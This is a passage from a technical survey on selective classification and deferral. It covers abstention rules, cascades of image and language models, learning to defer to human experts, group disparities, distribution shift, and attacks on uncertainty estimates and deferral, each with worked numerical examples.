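Each training example thus counts as one example of its true class and 1 − c examples of "abstain". Suppose c is 0.1 and an input's label probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. With the usual log loss, an ideal network would score the two labels and "abstain" in the proportions 0.7 to 0.3 to 0.9, so it would abstain. In general, it abstains whenever 1 − c is greater than the probability of the most likely label. This is Chow's rule, so any advantage over a good threshold must come from how real networks fall short of the ideal.

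Mao and colleagues' results weaken the case for training the classifier and rejector together. They trained a classifier in the ordinary way, then trained a rejector for it without changing the classifier. On three image datasets, this consistently did better than the leading methods that train both together. The comparison doesn't show how a plain confidence threshold would have done. In the example with inputs between 0 and 10, the rejector can also be trained after the classifier, as long as it receives the input and not just the confidence.

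Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a rejector built on a classifier's output can be added to an existing model, while an integrated one may require a new training algorithm. This matters when a pool contains classifiers from several organisations, because the developer may not be able to retrain them. A threshold is also easy to adjust when costs change, whereas a rejector trained for one value of c would need retraining.

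*Approximation Algorithms for Cascading Prediction Models* (2018) describes a compromise in which a second model estimates the first one's accuracy on each input, typically from numbers the first model computes while making its prediction. The system abstains when the estimate is below a threshold. This seems the best option for most systems, because the second model can correct a misleading confidence score and developers can still adjust or certify the threshold.

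### Unequal errors between groups

Jones and colleagues found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) that abstention can widen accuracy gaps between groups even while it improves average accuracy. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), which summarises the study, links this effect to spurious correlations, patterns that usually accompany the correct label but fail for some groups.

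Suppose a classifier relies on such a pattern, which holds for 900 patients and fails for many of the other 100. The numbers might look like this:

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering all: right answers | 855 of 900 (95%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 915 of 1,000 (91.5%) |
| At 80% coverage: right answers | 735 of 750 (98%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 760 of 800 (95%) |

Overall accuracy, in the last column, rises by 3.5 points, which makes abstention look effective, but the difference between the groups grows from 35 points to 48. In the smaller group, the pattern makes the classifier confident when it is wrong, so the threshold removes more right answers (35) than wrong ones (15).

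Jones and colleagues found that abstention can still work well if the classifier is equally accurate for all groups before it abstains. A training method called group distributionally robust optimisation can bring the groups' accuracies closer together by concentrating on the group with the highest loss, but it usually requires knowing which group each training example belongs to. Even if the system is equally accurate for all groups on the queries it answers, it might abstain more often for one group, whose members might then wait longer for a decision.

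In *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, Schreuder and Chzhen (2021) adjust a finished classifier to meet set limits on abstention and on disparate impact between groups, using only unlabelled examples. They found that a moderate amount of abstention can remove the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy. But disparate impact concerns how often each group receives a given answer, and without labels the adjustment can't check whether those answers are equally reliable across groups.

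Checking selective risk for each group requires labelled examples from every group. To certify that the risk is below 5% for one group, a developer needs at least 59 answers for its members, all of them correct. If the group makes up 5% of the population and the system answers half of its queries, a random sample would need about 2,360 labelled examples. Certifying the average risk across all groups would take about 74 if the system answers 80% of all queries.

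## Deferral to a person or another model

Abstention treats giving up a query as if it always cost the same. In a clinic, however, the query goes to a doctor, who may get it wrong too. Deferral therefore needs two competence estimates, one for the model and one for whoever receives the query. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved that the best rule is

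defer if (competence of the other party) − (competence of the model) > cost of asking

where a wrong answer costs 1. The table compares this rule with a system that gives up every query on which the model's competence is below 0.75.

| Model's competence | Expert's competence | Cost of asking | Average loss if the model answers | Average loss if the expert answers | Threshold of 0.75 | Two-sided rule |
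|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.35 | defer | keep |
| 0.65 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.40 | defer | keep |
| 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.07 | keep | defer |

In the first row, the expert is better than the model, but not by enough to justify asking. In the second, the expert is worse, so deferring would be a mistake even if it took no time or money. The third row shows the opposite error, keeping the model's prediction because it looks good enough when the expert is much better.

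A fixed threshold is right if the expert is equally reliable on every query. With an expert competence of 0.90 and a cost of 0.15, the two-sided rule defers whenever the model's competence is below 0.75. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proved a general version of this equivalence. They also give an example where it breaks down. A model is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, but the doctor is even worse at it, so the model should answer despite its uncertainty. (Neither may be good enough to act on, in which case a biopsy would be better than either answer.)

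### When the cheap model's confidence is enough

A cascade runs a model that needs little computation on every query and passes the doubtful ones to a model that needs more. This can greatly reduce the average computation per query. *Approximation Algorithms for Cascading Prediction Models* cites one image classifier that is 70.6% accurate and uses 569 million multiplications per image, and another that is 82.7% accurate and uses 23 billion. If the first classifier handled 70% of the images and passed on the rest, the average would be about 7.5 billion multiplications per image. At best, the cascades built in that paper needed half as many multiplications as leading single models of similar accuracy.

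Many cascades decide whether to pass a query to the second model using only the first model's confidence. Jitkrittum and colleagues showed that, even when this confidence is perfectly accurate, it is guaranteed to identify the best queries to pass on only if it ranks queries in the same order as the first model's advantage over the second. Suppose the first model's competence is 0.5 on query A and 0.6 on query B, while the second model's is 0.5 on A and 0.9 on B. A cascade that can pass on only one query would choose A, where the first model is less confident, and gain nothing, although passing on B would raise competence by 0.3.

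Researchers tested three situations in which deferring whenever the first model has low confidence goes wrong. In one, the first model was a small network that classified ImageNet photographs of all kinds, and the second was a larger network trained on all the dog photographs but only a fraction of the others. When that fraction was 100%, this rule worked about as well as the alternatives. When it was 4% or 2%, the rule sent the larger network many photographs that weren't of dogs. Comparing both models' confidence worked much better, but it requires running both models on every query, which a cascade is meant to avoid.

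Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small network to predict the gain from deferring to a second model that needs more compute, using only the first model's output. One version was trained on labels of +1 where only the second model was right, −1 where only the first was right, and 0 otherwise. If the second model specializes in dogs and the first divides its probability among several breeds, such a network can learn that deferring will probably help.

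The learned rules also outperformed confidence-based deferral when some classes had random training labels, because both models could only guess on those classes and deferring gained nothing. They did so too when many classes were rare in training but common in the test, because the larger network was more accurate on those classes. But when the specialist was also trained on 8% of the other photographs, the rule trained on these +1, −1 and 0 labels overfitted, even though its network had only two small hidden layers.

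### Cascades of language models

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derived a formula for how much a deferral score gains over passing on the same number of queries at random. For two models, averaged over all deferral rates,

gain = a₁(1 − a₁)(AUC₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(AUC₂ − ½)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies of the cheap and the expensive model. AUC₁ measures how well the score separates the cheap model's right answers from its wrong ones, and AUC₂ measures how well the same score does this for the expensive model. The second term counts against the cascade because, if the score is low when both models fail, the cascade passes on queries that the expensive model can't answer either.

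Suppose the accuracies are 60% and 80% and AUC₁ is 0.8. If the score carries no information about the expensive model's errors, the gain is 7.2 percentage points. If AUC₂ is also 0.8, the gain drops to 2.4 points. Bouchard found the same effect with simulated scores whose AUC₁ stayed at 0.90. As the scores increasingly reflected difficulty shared by all the models, the gain on a set of mathematics problems fell from 3.9 points to −1.1, which is worse than choosing at random.

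With real scores, cascades of two models chosen from a pool of eight were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate on average than the best single model for the same budget. Allowing more than two models added at most 0.43 points. The table shows the gain in points from two-model cascades for three of the nine scores. The two trained scores use the same numerical summaries of the question and answer as inputs.

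| Benchmark | Plain confidence | Trained to predict whether the current model is right | Trained to predict the gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.93 | 2.33 | 2.30 |
| TriviaQA | 5.72 | 5.27 | 7.20 |
| MATH | 2.80 | 2.13 | 3.46 |
| SimpleQA | 8.22 | 6.18 | 7.60 |
| LiveCodeBench | 7.01 | 4.65 | 7.32 |

Training on the gain worked better than training on correctness on four of the five benchmarks, as the theory suggests. But plain confidence, which needs no training, beat both trained scores on MMLU and SimpleQA, so using the better target doesn't always make up for having to learn it.

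Computing the score can also cancel a cascade's savings. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, asked a small model each question several times and measured how much its answers differed in meaning. On school mathematics problems, this measure predicted the small model's errors with an AUC of 0.871. But if the small model has to answer each question ten times, and a large-model answer costs 12 times as much as a small-model answer, the cascade is cheaper than always using the large model only if it defers fewer than one question in six.

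Pishehvar and colleagues also found that on artificial arithmetic problems, a rule that used only the number of digits and operations predicted errors as well as the repeated answers did. On questions about obscure facts, neither model had the knowledge, so deferring hardly helped. Sometimes the next model is worse than the first. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), a cascade of three models checked text for several types of false statement. For three types, it did best when the first model deferred on 20% to 30% of the items, but for another, every tested amount of deferral lowered accuracy.

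### Learning to defer

Cascades usually combine finished models. Learning to defer trains the classifier and the deferral rule together, using a record of the expert's answers. Madras and colleagues wrote the loss for the whole system as

system loss = sum over examples of [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × expert's loss]

where s is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't. A classifier trained this way can concentrate on the cases that the expert handles badly. Madras and colleagues found that it made systems more accurate and less biased than ordinary training with a reject option, but their decision makers were simulated.

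Because s jumps between 0 and 1, standard training methods can't minimise this loss directly. Madras and colleagues replaced s with a probability. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, instead added "defer" to the list of classes and used a substitute, or surrogate, loss. In the notation of Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, with no charge for asking, it amounts to

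training loss = loss for the true label + (1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0) × loss for "defer"

This loss is the surrogate for abstention from the previous section, with the expert's record in place of a constant. Suppose two labels have probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35 and the expert's competence is 0.60. An ideal network scores the two labels and "defer" in the proportions 0.65 to 0.35 to 0.60, so it predicts the first label, which has the highest score. If the expert's competence were 0.80, "defer" would have the highest score and the network would defer.

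A surrogate is useful only if minimising it also minimises the system's actual errors. If this holds when training can choose any function, the surrogate is Bayes-consistent, as Mozannar and Sontag's loss is. In practice, training is restricted to a limited family, such as linear functions. Minimising the surrogate could then miss a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule that, together with an expert, would get every case right. A surrogate is realizable H-consistent if minimising it over a family H always finds a perfect combination when H contains one. Later work showed that Mozannar and Sontag's loss lacks this property.

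Another kind of guarantee limits how far the system can be from the best in its family when training has not quite reached the minimum. For the usual log loss, and a family that contains the best possible function, Mao and colleagues proved that

excess system loss ≤ √2 × (number of experts + 1) × √(excess training loss)

With one expert and an excess training loss of 0.01, the bound allows the system's error rate to be as much as 28 percentage points above the best possible. With ten experts, the bound is above 100 percentage points, so it rules nothing out. These guarantees show that the training objective is the right one, but not that a particular system is close to the best possible error rate.

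Mao's 2025 dissertation also covers two-stage training, which trains the classifier first and then the deferral rule, and proves realizable consistency for it when each expert's cost is constant. In practice the cost depends on whether the expert is right. The two-stage losses in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) have all three guarantees for such costs with two experts, and with more under additional assumptions. One of the paper's losses for joint training has all three guarantees with several experts.

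### Why more experts can make training worse

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Experts Hurt* that adding experts can make a trained deferral system less accurate, even though a system that always made the best choice could simply ignore them. They gave an ImageNet classifier simulated dog experts, each 85% accurate on its own five breeds, 75% accurate on other dogs and guessing on everything else. As the number of experts grew, the accuracy of both the classifier and the whole system fell.

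The standard loss adds a "defer" term for every expert who was right, so the experts and the labels must share the network's probability. Suppose the two most likely labels have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. With ten experts of competence 0.8, an ideal network divides every probability and competence by 1 + 10 × 0.8 = 9, which leaves the labels with 0.067 and 0.033. Their order is still correct, but the gap has shrunk from 0.3 to 0.033, so a real network can easily get the order wrong.

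Liu and colleagues' remedy counts at most one correct expert per training example, the one the network currently ranks highest. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) instead uses separate probabilities for labels and experts.

### Estimating a person's competence from a few cases

All of these methods require the expert's answers on the training examples. A model can produce them with some computation, but people have to spend working time on them. For example, having 20 doctors read 500 scans each requires 10,000 readings.

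Suppose a doctor has read 40 scans with known diagnoses and got 32 right. The doctor's estimated competence is 0.80, with a 95% interval from about 0.65 to 0.90. If the model's competence is 0.70 and asking the doctor is worthwhile only if it raises accuracy by more than 0.05, the doctor's competence must exceed 0.75. The interval includes values on both sides of that threshold, so this record doesn't settle whether to defer. It is even weaker evidence about one type of scan. If the doctor was right on only three of the seven scans most like the query, local accuracy is 0.43. Shrinking that estimate towards the overall accuracy of 0.80, weighted as if it were ten more scans, gives (3 + 8)/17, or 0.65. The doctor may be worse at this type of scan or may have been unlucky.

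A deferral system can get more from a small sample of an expert's answers if it has learned from other experts. In *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024), Tailor and colleagues trained a system on many experts, giving it a small set of each one's answers and having it decide when to defer to that expert on other inputs. The system can then adapt to a new expert from a similar small set, without retraining. One version gives more weight to answers on inputs similar to the query, which makes it a learned form of local accuracy. This should work best when new experts have the same kinds of strengths and weaknesses as the earlier ones. If a doctor has an unusual weakness on one kind of scan, the sample would still need to include enough of those scans to reveal it.

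### When experts have limited time

If doctors can read only 100 of the day's 1,000 cases, the system should send them the 100 with the largest expected gain from a doctor's reading. These are not necessarily the 100 on which the model is least confident. Jitkrittum and colleagues showed that such a limit works like a higher cost of asking. If the expected gain exceeds the doctor's fee in 250 cases, the system has to raise the cost in its rule until only 100 qualify.

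A daily limit does not account for waiting time, which *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) addresses by considering congested experts. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and variable reading times, the average time from arrival to answer is the average reading time divided by the share of time the doctor is free. If readings average six minutes, this is 30 minutes when the doctor is busy 80% of the time and two hours at 95%. A few extra deferrals can therefore delay every case in the queue. Doctors who hurry to keep up may also be less accurate than they were on the scans used to estimate their competence.

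### Measuring whether deferral helped

Comparing doctors' accuracy on deferred cases with the model's accuracy on the rest is misleading, because the deferred cases are usually harder. If doctors are right on 75% of deferred cases and the model would have been right on only 50% of them, deferral raised accuracy on those cases by 25 percentage points. It would still look like a mistake if the doctors' 75% were compared with a model accuracy of 95% on the other cases.

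Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, make the right comparison by running the model on the deferred cases too:

effect of deferring = human accuracy on deferred cases − model accuracy on the same cases

They applied this to human labels from existing datasets and seven ways of learning to defer. The results for the most accurate system on each dataset included:

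| Task | Share deferred | Effect on the deferred cases |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs in ten classes | 10% | 26.5 points |
| Hate speech | 10% | 29.5 points |
| Chest X-rays | 20% | 20.9 points |
| Galaxy shapes | 10% | 9.6 points, not significant |

On the photographs, people were only 1.9 points more accurate than the model overall. Deferring the right tenth of the photographs to people raised the system's accuracy by about 2.7 points, which was better than asking people about every photograph and took a tenth of the human work. On the galaxies, the model was generally better than the people, and deferring more than about 30% of cases made the system worse.

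For the X-rays, the effect was 26.2 points for men at the same deferral rate, but smaller for women and not statistically different from zero. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral benefits male patients but not female ones. That goes too far, because an effect for women may still exist, and a direct test of the difference between the groups would be more informative. The labels also can't show how people behave when they receive the cases a system finds hard. Palomba and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bondi and others, which used wildlife photographs and found that performance depended on how people were told about the decision to defer.

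Sometimes the model's predictions on deferred cases are unavailable, for example because its owner won't share them with an outside auditor. Palomba and colleagues then use a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of the deferral threshold. If the model is right on 72% of the cases it barely keeps and doctors are right on 80% of those it barely defers, deferring raises accuracy near the threshold by about eight percentage points. This assumes that neither the model's nor the doctors' competence jumps at the threshold. The estimate doesn't apply to cases far from the threshold, and it requires a lot of data close to it. On the real datasets, most of the estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

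The effect at the threshold is still the right number for adjusting the threshold. If asking a doctor carries a penalty of 0.15 and doctors have time to spare, that effect should be 15 points. The system should defer more cases if the effect is larger and fewer if it is smaller.

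## Inputs unlike the reference data, and deliberate attacks

Every estimate based on similar cases assumes that the classifier behaves near the query as it did on the reference examples. Suppose a hospital's reference set contains scans from its own scanner, and a classifier labels nearly all of them correctly. This record can mislead the hospital in three ways.

The hospital might buy a new scanner whose images look unlike anything in the reference set. Even the nearest reference scans would then be a poor guide to the classifier's competence on a new image, but checking their distance from that image can detect this.

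The relation between inputs and labels might also change, for example if a new disease causes a shadow on scans that looks the same as a previously harmless one. Scans with this shadow are similar to many reference examples, so a distance check won't flag them. Only recent labels can show that the reference data is out of date.

An attacker might choose the input to deceive the system. If a classifier is right on 9,999 of every 10,000 inputs close to the query, its estimated competence there is almost 1, but an attacker can search for an input it gets wrong and submit that one every time.

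### Answering only some queries in new conditions

*Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization* (Müller, Radev and colleagues, 2023) tests image classifiers on a source left out of training. A network might train on photographs, paintings and sketches, for example, and then be tested on cartoons. Almost every cartoon is unfamiliar to such a network, so rejecting all unfamiliar images would leave hardly any to answer. The paper instead compares nine "incompetence scores", which should be higher where the network is more likely to be wrong. These include low confidence and the distance to the nearest training examples in the network's features. The comparison uses nine classifiers and 32 choices of left-out source from six datasets.

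The system abstained when an image's score exceeded the 95th percentile of scores for held-out images from the original sources, so setting the threshold requires no data from the new source. Accuracy generally fell as the score rose. In one illustration, the network correctly classified all nine of the cartoons with the lowest scores but only two of the nine with the highest.

The table gives medians, in percentage points except for coverage. "Gain" is the accuracy on accepted images minus the accuracy on all images from the new source. "Against original" is the accuracy on accepted images minus the network's accuracy on its original sources, so zero means abstaining fully made up for the change of source.

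| Dataset | Neighbour distance: gain | Against original | Coverage | Confidence: gain | Against original | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photographs, art, cartoons, sketches) | 11 | 0 | 66% | 7 | −4 | 84% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 8 | −13 | 82% | 8 | −12 | 84% |
| VLCS (four photograph collections) | 2 | −9 | 87% | 2 | −10 | 93% |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 32 | −8 | 37% | 4 | −38 | 85% |
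| DomainNet (six image styles) | 4 | −6 | 85% | 3 | −8 | 94% |
| SVIRO (car interiors) | 4 | 0 | 28% | 4 | 0 | 60% |

Median accuracy on accepted images reached the original accuracy on only two of the six datasets. Even on PACS, one of those two, accuracy ranged from about 12 points below the original to 5 points above when neighbour distance determined which images were accepted.

The two scores differed most clearly on the wildlife camera images. Accuracy dropped by roughly 40 points at new camera sites, yet the networks' confidence was still high enough to accept 85% of the images, while neighbour distance accepted only 37%. But on PACS and the wildlife images, Müller and colleagues found that a score using the network's features and one using only its class scores had similar accuracy at the same coverage, so they ranked images about equally well. The main advantage of using features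 seems to be that a threshold set on the old images rejects more when the images change.

They also tried to choose a threshold that would preserve the original accuracy. They used the original sources to estimate how the probability of an error increases with the score, then accepted only images whose estimated error probability was no higher than the network's original error rate. With ViM, a score that combines features and class scores, this recovered the original accuracy in most cases, but coverage was low. With class scores alone, coverage was higher, but accuracy often fell short, particularly on the wildlife images. The method depends on the relation between score and error staying the same in the new conditions, which the original data cannot confirm.

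None of the training methods tested for coping with new sources made networks consistently more accurate on accepted images than ordinary training did. When Müller and colleagues added images of classes the networks had never learned, up to a quarter of the test set, ViM was better than confidence at rejecting them.

### Diagnosing a change region by region

None of these scores can detect that labels have changed their meaning, because they use no labels from the new conditions. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *When Does Dynamic Ensembling Pay Off?*, assume that a developer can collect 512 labelled examples there. Their models predict numbers, not classes, but they ask the question that dynamic selection raises: should a system trust different models in different regions, or use one fixed weighting of the pool everywhere? Their diagnosis works as follows:

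1. Divide the new examples into eight regions by their features, ignoring the labels.
2. Using 205 of the examples, find the best fixed weights for the five models in the pool, and the best weights for each region.
3. Use five-fold cross-validation to compare the errors of the two weightings on examples left out of the fitting.

If the regional weights have the lower error, the local differences between models are large enough to be worth estimating from this many labels. Leaving examples out matters a lot because a region contains, on average, only about 26 of the 205 examples. Across 12 changes of place, time or population, the diagnosis had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the gain that regional weighting later achieved on test data, compared with 0.36 when no examples were left out and 0.02 for the amount of disagreement between models. The correlation for the diagnosis fell to 0.83 after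 Zhou and Lin added four more datasets.

In simulations, regional weighting helped only when the damage differed between regions and at least one model still performed well in each. Otherwise the gain was practically zero, however severe the change. When both conditions held, the gain was near zero with 64 labelled examples, modest with 128, and substantial only with 256. These sample sizes may not carry over to classification, but they are far larger than the handful of neighbours that most selection methods use.

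Zhou and Lin also built a selector that fits six alternatives to the fixed weighting. It uses the best one only if it beats the fixed weighting on a separate set of 92 labelled examples, by a margin that allows for chance. In a test on four new datasets, the selector kept the fixed weighting in 10 of 12 runs. In the other two, the alternatives it chose reduced the error by 11% and 16%. Without this check, the alternatives would have increased the error in 40 of 72 cases, and multiplied it by 30 in one case.

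The selector chose regional weighting in only one of 48 runs across all the tests. In 11 runs it chose to apply the same correction to the models' predictions for every input. So even when a change in conditions makes the old weights wrong, correcting the whole pool at once may be a better use of new labels than estimating competence locally.

### How far the model could be wrong

If nobody knows how conditions have changed, a system can ask how large a change its prediction would survive. Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, measure how far someone could alter the learned model before its prediction on the query changes. With p₁ and p₂ for the probabilities of the two most likely classes,

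robustness = (p₁ − p₂) / p₁

The size of an alteration is the largest factor by which it changes the odds between any two events. Lassance and De Bock proved that the prediction stays the same as long as this factor is below p₁/p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the top two class probabilities. If they are 0.6 and 0.3, the limit is 2 and the prediction's robustness is 0.5. If the top class has probability 0.4 and twelve others have 0.05 each, the limit is 8 and the robustness is 0.875, although confidence is lower.

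The metric is derived differently from earlier scores but often ranks inputs the same way. With two classes, its ranking is identical to that of confidence. For a neural network with any number of classes, it ranks inputs by the gap between the two highest class scores before the softmax, which Heng and Soh had already found to work better than confidence. The metric also doesn't measure how far the model is from the truth, so a network that is extremely confident far from its training data gets a high robustness value there. Lassance and De Bock warn that the metric may favour overconfident predictions and recommend calibrating the model first.

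They used the metric to switch between the two classifiers most accurate on validation data. The system normally uses the more accurate one, and switches to the runner-up when the runner-up's robustness exceeds the other's by more than a set factor. One version, RS-D, uses the factor that gives the combined system the highest validation accuracy. The other, RS-I, uses the factor above which the runner-up has its largest advantage.

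The pool contained a random forest and two kinds of gradient boosting, all of which combine decision trees. The comparison covered 15 datasets, first with the original labels and then with 5% of the training and validation labels changed at random. "Wins" is the number of datasets on which a method beat the single classifier with the best validation accuracy.

| Method | Average accuracy | Wins | Average accuracy, 5% wrong labels | Wins |
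|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best classifier | 89.57% | | 89.12% | |
| RS-D | 89.55% | 10 | 89.22% | 9 |
| RS-I | 89.60% | 11 | 89.16% | 12 |
| META-DES | 89.36% | 10 | 88.91% | 6 |
| KNORA-Eliminate | 89.33% | 9 | 88.96% | 5 |
| KNORA-Union | 89.29% | 10 | 88.90% | 7 |
| Multiple classifier behaviour | 89.13% | 4 | 88.41% | 3 |

RS-I won most often, but its average lead over always using the single best classifier was 0.03 percentage points, or 0.04 when some labels were wrong. About 70% of its average lead over META-DES on the original labels comes from one dataset, vowel, on which META-DES fell three points behind the single best classifier. Switching by robustness therefore looks safer than selecting by neighbours when one classifier is clearly better than the rest, but hardly more accurate than not switching. Random label errors are a mild test of changed conditions, because the inputs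 stay the same and the errors follow no pattern.

### Checking neighbours at every layer

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The alteration is often too small for a person to notice, and the classifier may be more confident in its wrong answer than it was in the right one. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, reasoned that such an input must start out close to examples of its true class and end up close to examples of the wrong one, as the network's successive layers transform it. Their method looks for this inconsistency:

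1. At every layer, find the 75 training examples whose features there are most similar to the query's.
2. For each possible label, count the neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label.
3. Compare this count with the counts for held-out examples and their true labels. The label's score is the share of held-out examples with at least as many dissenting neighbours.
4. Return the label with the highest score, and report that score as the answer's credibility.

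Suppose a network has four layers, so the method finds 300 neighbours, and 40 of them have a label other than "six". If only 5% of the held-out examples had 40 or more neighbours whose labels differed from their own, the credibility of "six" is 0.05. Credibility measures how unusual this many mismatches would be, not how competent the classifier is on the input, and an answer with a credibility of 0.05 may well be right.

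The method was about as accurate as the original network on ordinary images, but it gave unfamiliar images much lower scores than the network did. When Papernot and McDaniel gave a digit-reading network pictures of letters, the network's average confidence was 33% and the method's average credibility was 6%. For a network trained on house numbers and given photographs of animals and objects, the figures were 52% and 15%. Credibility was also low on most adversarial examples made with existing attacks. An attack designed against the method succeeded on 19.6% of handwritten digits and 70.0% of house numbers, but Papernot and McDaniel noted that it often changed the image so much that a person might also read it differently.

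Later tests were less favourable. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) used a stronger attack on handwritten digits. With the same limit on changes to each pixel, the method classified 17% of attacked images correctly, compared with 89% under the earlier attack. Rejecting answers with a credibility below 0.1 still let through 28% of the successful attacks, and 43% when the attacker could make somewhat larger changes. This threshold also reduced accuracy on ordinary digits from 98.8% to 91.2%. A loss of this size is expected because, by the definition of credibility, the threshold can reject up to about a tenth of ordinary inputs. Sitawarin and Wagner still considered credibility a better warning than softmax confidence, although their attack was not designed to raise credibility.

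A follow-up, *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019), suggests that learning features without labels, or adding attacked inputs to the training data (adversarial training), can give more robustness than an ordinary network has.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that recognising an attacked input and abstaining is nearly as hard as classifying it correctly. Suppose a system classifies the original input correctly, and either answers correctly or abstains when an attacker moves that input by at most ε. One could then classify any input moved by up to ε/2 by searching within ε/2 of the moved input for a point that the system accepts, and returning that point's label. The original input is one such point, and every such point is within ε of the original, so its label must be right. The search would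 take far too much computation to be practical, but Tramèr used the result to check published claims and found that those for 12 of 14 detectors implied classifiers far more robust than any known.

### Attacks on abstention and deferral

An attacker can harm a system that abstains without changing the classifier's answers, by making the score used to decide when to abstain a less reliable predictor of errors. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) focuses on attacks that make a system overconfident on inputs that it gets wrong or that are unlike its training data. The system then acts on answers it should have withheld.

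*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) measured the effect of an attack on confidence alone. The attack made tiny changes to photographs without access to the internals of the ImageNet classifier it targeted. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 76.01%, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the attack. But its selective risk, averaged over all levels of coverage, doubled from 7.0% to 14.2%. Random ordering would give 24%, so the attack removed about two fifths of the benefit of ranking by confidence.

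*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) examines adversarial training as a possible defence. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), a standard attack lowered an adversarially trained classifier's accuracy from 85% to 52% and raised its average selective risk from 3.4% to 15.4%. Most of that increase comes from the extra errors rather than a failure of the confidence score, since even a perfect ranking would give an average selective risk of about 14.2% at 52% accuracy. The chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 87% to 97%. Abstention could therefore still remove most of the errors if the classifier answered only about half the queries, though an attack on confidence itself would be a harder test.

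Attackers can also target the decision to defer. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) considers systems that send each query to one of several models or people. By making small changes to inputs, an attacker can send queries to a model or person who is worse at that kind of case, or overload one of them with needless deferrals. An attacker could also direct queries to an associate, such as a specialist who is paid for each case. This can work even if the specialist answers every query correctly.

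Montreuil and colleagues propose SARD, a defence that trains the deferral rule on the worst small change an attacker could make to each input. They prove that its training objective leads to the right allocation in the limit, and report that it resists attacks that seriously harm existing systems. SARD covers only changes up to a chosen size, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who can submit an entirely different input.

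### An operator who fakes uncertainty

The operator of a system can also abuse abstention. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly refusing them. The lender alters its model to report low confidence for that group, so the system sends them to a slow and demanding review that many will abandon. The model still predicts the right label for them, so an audit of its accuracy finds nothing wrong.

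The table shows the effect on four datasets. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of similar confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each band. The last column gives the gap in the band the operator moved the group into.

| Prediction | Affected group | Share of data | Accuracy, before and after | Calibration error, before and after | Gap in the band |
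|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under 35, low credit score, home improvement loan | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.11 |
| High income | Married, in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.09 |
| Age from a photograph | White men | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.33 |
| Type of object | Willow trees | 1.0% | 84.0%, 83.9% | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.58 |

Accuracy hardly changes, but calibration does. If a model reports a confidence of 0.6 for people about whom it is right 94% of the time, the gap is 0.34. Other people in the same confidence band, about whom the model is genuinely unsure, make the gap look smaller. An audit should check each band separately, because a small group has little effect on the overall average. The willow result is puzzling because changing the confidence of 1% of the inputs can raise the overall calibration error by at most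 0.02, not the 0.12 reported. Either the alteration also affected other images or the figures come from different samples.

Rabanser and colleagues propose an audit in which the auditor learns only whether the model passed, so the operator can keep the model secret. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement true without revealing anything else. The operator first commits to one model, so that it can't substitute another. It then runs that model on the auditor's labelled reference set and proves that the reported confidences come from it. Finally, it proves that the gap between confidence and accuracy is below an agreed limit in every confidence band.

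The proof took 0.42 seconds per reference example for the loan model. The age model is a much larger network, and its proof would need an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per photograph, so 1,000 photographs would take almost four days.

The audit works only if the reference set contains enough of the affected group. As Rabanser and colleagues removed members of the group from it, the faked uncertainty became harder to detect. An honest lender can also fail the audit, because models can be badly calibrated by accident. And a lender could pass while still treating a group badly. If it collects little data about some applicants, its model's uncertainty about them may be high but well calibrated, and they will face the same slow review.
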